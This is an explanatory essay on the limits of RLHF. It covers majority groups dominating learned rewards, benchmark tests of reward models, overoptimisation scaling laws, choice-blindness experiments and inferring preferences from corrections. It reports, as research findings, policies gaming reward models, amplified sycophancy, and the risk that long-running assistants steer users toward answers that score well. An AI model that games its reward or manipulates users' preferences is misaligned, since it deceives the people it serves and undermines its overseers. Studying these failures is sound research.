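But the learned reward also contains everything else that the crowd wants, and there the largest group can take over. Lin and Brown proved that the learned ranking is exactly one group's ranking once that group supplies more than a certain share of the comparisons:

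(n − 1) / (m + n)

where n is the number of options. To find m, take each pair of options that people disagree about, count how many other options the group ranks between them, and use the smallest count. In the leaflet example there are three summaries. People disagree about A and B, and the 60% group ranks nothing between those two, so m is 0 and the threshold is two-thirds. This is easy to check. If a share p of evaluators rank the summaries A, B, C, then A's average win rate is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A overtakes B when p passes two-thirds. Beyond that point, the learned order would be the same if the minority had never taken part.

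Lin and Brown confirmed both effects in simulation, with one type of user supplying ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it overvalued whatever the majority wanted, such as a robot that stands still instead of running. A developer who wanted to reuse only the crowd's concern for safety in a new task would also carry over the majority's other preferences.

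They learned a set of behaviours that should all be safe and that suit different kinds of user, then trained a controller to switch between these behaviours to do the new task. They tested this on six simulated robot tasks. In the table, a reward of 1 matches the reward of a method that knew the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 matches the safety violations of a method that ignored safety.

| Method | Average reward | Average safety cost |
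|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Knows the true safety penalty | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Adds the crowd's reward to the task's, weighted equally | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Switches between learned behaviours (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Learns from comparisons about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The switching method removed nearly all the violations and lost less than a tenth of the reward. Its average results barely changed when one group supplied most of the data, whereas adding the two rewards together worked noticeably worse.

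Lin and Brown also ran a small test with text. The system chose between two given responses to a single query, and the simulated users, split 80 to 20, agreed only on avoiding harmful responses. The switching method never chose a harmful response, while a method that ignored safety had a safety cost of 0.24. But the switching method scored lower on the task itself, with 0.75 compared with 0.95 for the other method.

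All the users in these experiments were simulated with formulas. The researchers gave each one the same safety penalty and used it to generate the user's choices, so the experiments show that a learner can recover a shared preference when one exists, but not that real groups of people have one. Randomly flipping some of the simulated choices made the system less safe. Real evaluators' mistakes are harder to deal with than random flips, since the evaluators may all miss the same wrong dose.

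Real people may also not share such a strict penalty. Many would accept a slightly less complete list of side effects if it meant their father would read the summary. When requests were toxic, Chatbot Arena voters favored unsafe answers, which suggests that at least the people who typed those requests don't share the penalty. Lin and Brown acknowledge that people may not always agree on safety.

Training may fail to preserve a preference even when every evaluator shares it. In the proof, the learned reward can rank every option freely, but an actual reward model scores all answers with the same set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe another proof, that this can reverse a unanimous preference. For example, if most comparisons are about tone, the best overall fit may get tone right but misjudge a rarer feature, and so rank a pair the opposite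 way from every evaluator. This second proof shows only that such reversals can happen, not how often they do, and none occurred in Lin and Brown's own check on safe and unsafe behaviour.

When developers can already name a concern, asking about it directly seems easier than inferring it from choices that people made for other reasons. Lin and Brown generated comparisons about safety alone (last row of the table), and the resulting system was as safe as the one that knew the true penalty and did slightly better on the tasks than their own method. Anthropic had similarly needed to ask its crowdworkers about harm separately.

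## Does the learned preference hold where nobody gave feedback?

A reward model could predict every choice in its training data and still be useless for a different kind of request. For example, a model trained only on labelers' judgments of blood-pressure leaflets could be useless for scoring a summary of a chemotherapy protocol.

The chemotherapy protocol is a new prompt, but training can also produce new kinds of answers to an old one. Reinforcement learning may lead the model to write summaries of the same leaflet that are unlike any a labeler saw.

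InstructGPT's success with some requests in French and about code is encouraging, but the finished model's success may partly come from GPT-3's pretraining. Tests of the reward model itself give more direct evidence.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Developers usually test a reward model on sets of answers where they already know which answer is best. RewardBench, the most widely used such test, relied on prompts that were already public. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and passes if the right one gets the highest score. Random scores would pass 25% of the time.

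Reward models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2, which uses unfamiliar prompts, than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, because RewardBench 2 compares the right answer with three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Scores on the two tests also matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues had trained, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the older test.

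The results varied a lot by skill. In one group of questions, some of the wrong answers came from models told to make subtle factual errors. The best reward models picked the accurate answer about 85% of the time, although two language models supplied the labels and people only spot-checked them. The 21 top-ranked models scored between 88% and 97% on safety, but two-thirds of them scored below 50% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". A general preference for safe answers seems to carry over to new prompts better than a preference for answers that follow the details of a request.

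A good score on such a test doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and the quality of the chosen answers correlated strongly with the benchmark score (0.87). When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, very low scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had started from a different language model than the policy or learned from different prompts.

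*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggests one reason for the mismatch. A benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, while reinforcement learning uses only its scores for answers the language model writes during training. If those answers differ much from the benchmark's, the benchmark accuracy may be misleading.

### What the base model brings

A reward model is built on a pretrained language model, so when the human comparisons contain little about a question, its scores may reflect the text that language model was trained on more than the feedback.

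*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked 54 versions of a question about the greatest or worst thing ever and examined how the models scored one-word answers. Earlier work had found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and a Llama-based one to forms of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Among the ten models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any training on preferences.

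They then trained their own reward models on each base, using the same comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On another dataset, about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's training method preserves some of the base model's abilities, so it may have preserved the bias too.

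The experiment with identical data is good evidence that the comparisons alone don't determine what a reward model rewards. However, Christian and colleagues tested only a few model families, and one-word answers to grand questions are very different from summaries about medicine.

The base model's influence can also be useful. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a Qwen model were especially good at judging maths, whichever preference data they had learned from. This fits Leike and colleagues' hope that feedback would only have to point to concepts a system already has. But the base model's influence makes success on new prompts harder to interpret. A reward model might score the right chemotherapy dose highly because its base model was trained on text about chemotherapy, not because labelers conveyed anything about doses. To credit the labelers' comparisons for the score,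 researchers would have to change the comparisons, keep the base model the same, and see whether the score changed.

### How training outruns the reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on new kinds of answer in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how true quality changes as a model trains harder against a reward model. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so they simulated the evaluators with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and defined its "gold" score as the true reward.

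The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised answers against a smaller model's score and measured how the gold score changed. They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

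They measured how far this moved the outputs from the starting model by

d = √KL(π, π₀)

the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4.

The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

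reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model's reward is set at zero. In the best-of-n formula, a is the rate at which quality first improves, and b determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method and on the reward model's size and data. The table uses this formula with a = 1 and b = 0.1.

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
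| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5. By d = 10 the answers are no better than the starting model's, even though the reward model may score them far higher. If b were 0.05 instead, the true reward would peak at d = 10 with a value of 5.

These values are illustrative, since reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. The experiment went up to 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results at 60,000.

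Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better among those that evaluators saw, a reward model could learn that length is good without limit, and training against it might produce a summary as long as the leaflet. The researchers favored this explanation because random errors in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Picking the answer with the highest score partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so the true reward should rise more slowly than the score, but under ordinary assumptions about the errors it would still rise.

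Sycophancy is amplified when people's choices already lean toward it, but in Gao and colleagues' experiment quality fell even though the labels were perfect by definition. They acknowledged that their design leaves out any mismatch between evaluators' labels and what people really want, so using human labels would add that mismatch to the problem they found.

DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation.

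### Fresh comparisons, ensembles and penalties

The most direct remedy is to keep asking. Developers can collect comparisons of the model's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue, so that the reward model learns about the answers training now produces. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of doing this in k rounds:

true reward = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. If so, four rounds would quadruple the highest achievable reward. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

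Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated evaluator. In the first round, the true reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive at the same divergence. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

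The best results came from training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far and restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, but it did worst, because a policy that had already overoptimised was hard to repair. Fresh comparisons are therefore more useful for improving the reward model than for repairing an overoptimised policy.

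Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. The developer can average the scores or use the lowest, which is high only if every model scores the answer highly. When Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from all the rounds, they did no better than with the newest alone. With reward models about twice as large, both averaging and taking the lowest score came close to the results from pooling all the comparisons. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. If they share a base model and learned from the same labelers, they may well all give a high score to the same misleading summary.

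Developers can also increase the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the true reward at any distance, though the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings. In the worked example, a penalty could hold the model at d = 5, but it couldn't raise the reward there above 2.5. Real developers also have no gold score for finding the peak.

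Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer some guidance on where to stop. They proved that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons justify an increase in K of only about 2.3.

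Researchers tested how more data affects reward models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold-standard score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons improves the score only 88% as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, despite requiring ten times as many new judgements. An ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests, so the flattening is more certain than the exact curve.

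The proof assumes that the quality of one answer is unrelated to the quality of any other. Comparing two leaflet summaries would then give no information about a third, so RLHF could not generalise as it normally does. The reward models in the experiment could generalise to new answers, but their results still flattened. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested this with human judgements or by training a policy.

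### The reason or its usual signs

Suppose that good summaries of medicine leaflets usually put the dose on its own line. A reward model could learn to reward that layout instead of the correct dose. It would still pick the right summary of a chemotherapy protocol if good summaries of protocols used the same layout. So success on a new prompt may show only that good answers to it share a familiar feature, such as layout. A better test is to have the model compare a summary that puts the wrong dose on its own line with one that gives the right dose in the middle of a paragraph.

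The subtle factual errors in RewardBench 2 come closer to such a test. The best reward models score about 85% on them, which suggests that these models respond to more than layout, though simpler ones may not. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), a standard Bradley–Terry reward model did badly on a test of bias because it relied on superficial patterns, but it was also the baseline that the paper's own method was meant to beat.

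*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studies reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. In one example, someone says their presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly picks a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but the reason it writes is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points.

Lai and colleagues compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, on three sets of paired answers. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts that came with an unsound reason.

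| Test set | Qwen3-14B correct | RRM-32B correct | Qwen3-14B unsound | RRM-32B unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were almost equally accurate, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons far more often. When the researchers used each one to train the same language model, the reward rose steadily both times. The language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

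Across all the reward models tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. The share of verdicts that were correct and had a sound reason correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, so they are less precise than they look.

Training a reward model to give correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. They then rewarded the model only when both the verdict and the reason were right. Policies trained with this version averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 for policies trained with the verdict-only version.

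Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the reasons against reference explanations that it had written itself, sometimes by summarising human comments. The written reasons also may not be what produced the verdicts. But the difference between the two policies doesn't depend on those grades. It shows that two reward models can look equally good on new prompts and still lead training in opposite directions.

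Success on new prompts is weak evidence that a reward model has learned the reason behind a preference. Optimisation is a harder test, because it searches for high-scoring answers and will find those that have the usual signs of quality without the quality itself. For an unstated preference, such as the right dose, developers can test for this before optimisation by writing pairs in which one answer has the usual signs and the other satisfies the actual reason. They can't easily do this for a tacit preference, such as how much warning is too much, because nobody can say exactly what the reason is, so they have to show evaluators the answers that training produces and ask for their preferences again.

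## Did the preference exist before the comparison?

In 2022 the writer Brian Christian described the backflip experiment in a talk at Yale. The forum post *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* has a transcript of a question from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who pointed out that the evaluators already knew what a backflip was, so they could recognise a better one. She was more concerned about entirely new kinds of event, such as a pandemic or the arrival of the internet, which people are bad at predicting or describing in advance. Such events may change so much that earlier judgements of "this is better than that" no longer hold.

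Christian agreed and talked about models that are suitably uncertain. Paul answered that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is different from meeting something that fits none of those categories.

Her question gives reason to doubt that people already have a settled preference for comparisons to record. The doubt is stronger for tacit preferences, such as how frank a summary of a medicine leaflet should be about side effects.

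### Choices that change the chooser

Paul asked about changes in the world, and some of the forum's commenters connected her question to her book *Transformative Experience*, which is about changes in the person. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes her definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it changes them enough to revise their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. Having a first child may be transformative in both ways.

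Suppose an evaluator without children compares two answers to someone who asks whether to become a parent. One answer dwells on lost freedom and the other on the closeness between parent and child. The evaluator has to choose without knowing what parenthood is like. They would know after having a child, but by then they may care about different things. More information and time normally bring a person closer to one considered preference, but here there may be two, one from before parenthood and one from after, and comparisons can't show which one a model should follow.

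It is unclear how often this happens in smaller matters. In a discussion of the essay *We don't know our own values but reward bridges the is-ought*, a commenter imagined trying a new food and liking it, and argued that there is no fact about whether they had always liked it. On this view, someone who values a thing when young and stops valuing it later has changed their values rather than discovered something about them. A reply brought up the distinction in Bayesian decision theory between a person's actual utility, which stays fixed, and their estimate of it, which changes as they learn. Standard RLHF relies on something like a fixed utility, because it fits one reward to choices people made at different times.

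One commenter didn't see Paul's question as an objection to RLHF, because developers can use RLHF to train a model to ask questions when it is uncertain what someone prefers. Another participant thought this was fair but incomplete, since the model would also have to be uncertain in the right situations. That might mean training it on drastic surprises, which the participant hadn't seen anybody do.

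A further reply explained why asking may not be enough. Sometimes the person has the right answer and the model lacks it, so a question solves the problem. In other cases, several answers fit equally well with everything the person has valued so far, and picking one is more like "calling one of them into existence". If the sender has no view on how frank the summary should be, asking will still get an answer, but the question will have helped to produce it. That seems fine if the sender knows they are making a decision. The commenter worried that models that treat every question as having a hidden right answer would settle the open ones in ways people wouldn't approve of.

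### Answers that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave the classic evidence that people partly construct their preferences while answering. In their experiments in the early 1970s, people judged pairs of bets with similar average values, one offering a good chance of a small prize and the other a small chance of a large prize. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average. Many people chose the likelier prize when asked which bet they would rather play, but put a higher price on the other bet when asked what each was worth, a pattern called preference reversal. If both answers had come from an existing preference, they should have matched.

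Developers face the same issue when they decide whether evaluators should choose between two answers or score each one. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of feedback on the same 500 pairs of answers, with scores from 1 to 7. The scores and choices agreed for only 40.6% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, the answers tied under one method but not the other. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those where neither method gave a tie.

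This resembles preference reversal but isn't a clean test of it. The researchers collected scores and choices independently, so many of the reversals could be ordinary disagreement between people. Even with the same method, an annotator agreed with the majority of three others only about 63% of the time. The mismatched pairs also tended to be closer in quality. But in one example, the people making choices favoured an answer for being dense, while the people giving scores marked it down for the same reason.

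The form of the question also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with a reference model's answers, the reward model trained on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the model trained on choices lost its lead. It improved the win rate by 4.3 points and the model trained on scores improved it by 5, a difference that may be chance.

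### Defending a choice nobody made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. In similar experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

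Wu (2026), who reports those figures in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people comparing chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs from Anthropic's data. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why. The workers noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One had picked an answer that explained how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

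Wu concludes that the signal in RLHF depends on how developers ask for it. But missing 91% of the swaps doesn't mean that people made up 91% of their preferences. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember a text from moments earlier to notice a swap, whereas annotation sites often keep both answers on the screen. Some people may also have noticed and kept quiet, since nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap afterwards. The reasons people gave also often reflected their original choice. When Wu compared these reasons with the texts, 34.5% matched the answer the participant had really chosen, 21% matched the swapped one, and most of the rest were too vague to tell. A better test, which Wu leaves for future work, would be to show people the same pairs again weeks later and see whether they choose the same way.

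The experiment is stronger evidence against trusting people's explanations, such as those from Community Alignment's annotators. A fifth of the reasons in Wu's study matched an answer that the person had turned down. In follow-up studies of choice blindness, people's later choices tended to favour the faces they had been tricked into defending. This is more troubling for RLHF because the trick apparently changed the preference.

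AI judges don't solve the problem. Wu calmly and falsely told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them nearly always corrected the false claim, but some apparently did so only by checking their earlier reasoning in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when it had written out its reasons, compared with 51.7% when it had only named its choice.

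If people have no preference between two answers, a reward model may still learn one. Wu trained reward models on data with a random half of the labels reversed, so the labels contained no information about quality. The smaller model still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Developers could easily miss a milder version of this problem, because reversing 30% of the labels reduced the model's accuracy on new pairs by only 4.5 percentage points.

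People's preferences agree closely, which suggests that they don't make all of them up on the spot. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators compared the aesthetic quality of images, and each person's ranking correlated with the group's at between 0.78 and 0.92. They agreed less when they scored the images one at a time. Agreement doesn't prove that the preferences existed before the comparison, since people could construct the same preference from the same features. But if they do so reliably, a developer can still predict what they will choose.

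### Beliefs about a rule as a whole

A person can also have a firm preference that never shows up in comparisons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies people who judge an automated decision rule by several priorities at once. Each comparison covers only one of the cases the rule decides, so it is hard to express priorities about how cases relate to each other, such as spreading benefits evenly or treating similar people alike.

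In one of their examples, a rule hands out two equally valuable goods, one at a time, to two people, Ann and Ben. Suppose someone cares only about equality, so a rule is worth 1 if each person gets one good and 0 if either gets both. This person is asked whether Ann or Ben should get the first good. Choosing Ann adds 1 if Ben will get the second good and subtracts 1 if Ann will. The person isn't told who will get it. If they weigh both possibilities equally, the two effects cancel out. The same happens with the question about the second good, so this person's choices look like those of someone who doesn't care how the goods are distributed.

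Now suppose the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and Ann's share of the goods a weight of 0.1, perhaps because Ann needs them slightly more.

| Rule | Equality | Ann's share | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to Ann | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equality cancels out of both comparisons, so the choices show only that this person favours Ann. A system that learned from them would give Ann both goods, an outcome the person values at 0.10, when one they value at 0.95 was available. Flanigan and Si proved that comparisons can't reveal a priority that always cancels in this way. Even a developer who suspected it was there couldn't detect it with unlimited data.

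For a medical assistant, the priority might be to give men and women the same warnings about the same tablets. A labeler who compares two summaries for one patient can't express this preference, because either summary could come from an assistant that treats men and women the same.

The cancellation is exact only if people give equal weight to everything the rule might do elsewhere. In practice, someone who has just given Ann the first good would probably give Ben the second. Developers could also ask about both goods together, and "one each" would easily beat "both to Ann". Asking about everything together is harder with a language model, which answers countless prompts, but developers could show labelers how it treats a batch of similar patients. Most of Flanigan and Si's examples are simpler decisions than a chatbot's, but their theorem is about what comparisons can reveal, not how complicated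 the system is.

### Torn or indifferent

Flanigan and Si's other concern is conflict. They contrast a runaway trolley that will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers with one that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. Many people would struggle to choose decisively in either case, in the first because they have strong reasons on both sides, and in the second because they have hardly any reason on either. A forced choice makes them pick an option anyway, and the data don't record why the choice was hard.

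Their model keeps the evidence for each option separate. It adds up the priorities that favour A, weighted by importance, and does the same for B. Someone is indifferent if the total evidence is below a threshold. They are conflicted if the total reaches the threshold but the gap between the two sides is small relative to the total. The table applies this to leaflet summaries, with invented numbers. It sets the threshold for indifference at 0.2 and counts a person as conflicted if the gap is less than 30% of the total.

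| Summary A and summary B | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Gap | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, wrong dose | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | Prefers A |
| Full warning, calmer text | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflicted |
| "Tablet", "pill" | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifferent |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap, so it predicts the same nearly even split for the last two pairs. Flanigan and Si proved that their model reduces to Bradley–Terry and similar models when no priority depends on other cases and nobody is ever conflicted or indifferent.

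An even split would at least show that the choice was close. But a labeler who can't decide between the full warning and the calmer text may fall back on a habit, such as always following the priority they consider most important, so the data appear to show a firm preference they don't have. When Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved indecision by habit or at random, learning was much less accurate on some measures and slightly less accurate on others. Letting the simulated people report indecision often made learning substantially faster, even when the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference.

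An "I can't decide" button would have its own problems. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some human annotators never declared a tie, while others did so for up to 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group, which may mean that they were avoiding difficult distinctions. Developers would also have to change how they train the reward model. Bansal and colleagues discarded ties before training because the standard loss can't use them, even though GPT-3.5 had declared a tie in 47% of its comparisons. A tie on the leaflet's warning is useful because the developer then knows to ask the sender or a pharmacist instead of relying on the reward model.

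### What a preference leaves out

Some conflicts may have no resolution, however good the questionnaire is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must choose between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may think that neither option is better, but also not think that the two are equally good.

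A small improvement shows the difference between finding two options equal and being torn between them. If the two countries were exactly equal, an extra $10 a year in one of them would make it the better choice. For a person torn between freedom and security, the extra $10 wouldn't settle the choice. A single reward per option can't represent this, because either one reward is higher or the two are the same and the $10 breaks the tie.

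Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this in a broader argument against what they call the preferentist approach, which assumes preferences represent human values adequately and tries to align AI with them. They argue that preference is a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. Values such as honesty, health and humour are "thick" because they also describe what is good about an option. People construct their preferences from these values, so a developer who knows only the preferences will struggle to predict which choices people would endorse in a new situation. For example, two labelers might both choose the gentle summary, one because it is kind and the other because it is brief, but they would disagree if the kinder summary were longer.

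The paper therefore proposes modelling human decisions in three stages. People evaluate the options by each relevant value, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. The weighing can depend on context and leave some options unranked.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should be guided by the norms that suit their social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, instead of by preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system should help negotiate its norms. A person's preferences can change, conflict or be unacceptable to others, and norms can give guidance where preferences don't. A good pharmacist would mention the ibuprofen warning even to a customer who would rather not read it.

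This is closer to current practice than it sounds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF evaluators usually judge how well an answer meets the standards for its kind, such as following the instruction, rather than whether it is good for the person overall. OpenAI's guidance for the InstructGPT labelers already described how a good assistant should behave. Norms would make it clearer what evaluators are judging, but someone would still have to decide what the norms require, such as how frank a good pharmacist should be with a nervous patient. Developers would probably decide this by showing people examples and asking which is better, and those people might also construct their judgements on the spot. The people with a stake in the norms might also disagree about them.

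The objection about thin preferences also applies more to the labels than to the trained model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts, so a label without reasons might still be enough to point to one of those concepts, as Leike and colleagues hoped. Whether it points to the right one is again a problem of identification.

### When a useful model is enough

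A defender of RLHF can accept much of this and reply that a reward model only has to help choose outputs that people are glad to have, whether or not it describes anything in their heads. By that standard, it hardly matters whether the sender liked headings before seeing a summary with headings, as long as they like the summary they get. InstructGPT did well by this standard, even with labelers who had produced none of its training data.

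This is a good defence for narrow tasks with modest stakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves consider a single reward reasonable for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. But if the evaluators had no view until they saw the two answers, the comparison helped to create their preference, so it can't have captured one they already held.

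The defence also needs a way to measure usefulness. If developers measure it with another round of comparisons, the result may depend on the form of the question, as it did for Bansal and colleagues. Testing whether the father understood his dose would avoid this problem, but many tacit preferences, such as those about tone, have no such test.

A useful ranking of single answers is also not enough when people care about how a system treats different cases, or when they are torn over something serious. A reward model will always rank one of the sender's two summaries first, even if the sender has strong reasons for each and would want to make that decision personally.

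The defence is weakest for assistants that work with a person over months or years. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise its total reward across many requests would gain by steering the user towards requests that score well. Ordinary RLHF on single answers avoids this because the prompt is fixed. Over a longer period, the assistant could also change the preferences people use to judge it. A user who reads only soothing summaries for a year may come to prefer them, and the user's ratings would then make it look as if the assistant had understood that person from the start.

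## Can unstated preferences be inferred from use, or written down instead?

Paid labelers judge answers for people they have never met. A labeler who compares two summaries of a medicine leaflet doesn't know that the user's father lives alone, or that he stopped taking his last tablets after reading about the side effects. The user knows both facts and may reveal them by asking the assistant to change its summary. Developers could learn from such requests instead of from labelers' rankings, or they could write down how an assistant should summarize a leaflet and train it on that text.

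### Learning from corrections

When someone responds to an answer with "make it shorter" or "show the derivation", they presumably expect to like the next answer better. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, built a method on this assumption, which they call the implicit-preference hypothesis. In symbols, the hypothesis is

average of (R(after) − R(before)) > 0

where R(before) and R(after) are the user's satisfaction with the answers before and after the feedback. It concerns an average because single follow-ups are unreliable. The model may misunderstand one, and another may only move the task along. Wang and colleagues expect such accidents to differ from one conversation to the next, while the user's preference keeps coming back. Each request is explicit, but the general preference behind the requests may be one the user has never stated, such as wanting to see every step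 of an argument.

As a language model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. For each of a user's past conversations, UPSHIFT computes the difference between these numbers for the first answer and for an answer that came after feedback, then averages the differences across conversations. When the user asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a small multiple of this average to the model's internal numbers, which pushes the new answer in the same direction. The model's parameters don't change, and nobody has to describe the user in words.

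If the sender has asked for plainer language in conversations about medicines, a pension and a boiler, the changes specific to each topic should mostly cancel out in the average, leaving the change towards plainer language. But if the sender wanted less detail about medicines and more about pensions, that preference would cancel out too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single direction can't represent preferences that depend on the task.

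The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users. To simulate each user, a language model received a real person's public LinkedIn profile and played that person in 60 short conversations with an assistant that couldn't see the profile. The researchers then collected steered and unsteered answers on ten new topics per user. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the profile and picked the answers the person would supposedly prefer.

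The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. With the best settings, steering raised the average rating from 1,364 to 1,605 with Qwen3-8B as the assistant, and from 1,342 to 1,592 with the larger Qwen3-32B. Under the standard Elo formula, the higher-rated side wins about 80% of the time when the gap is this large.

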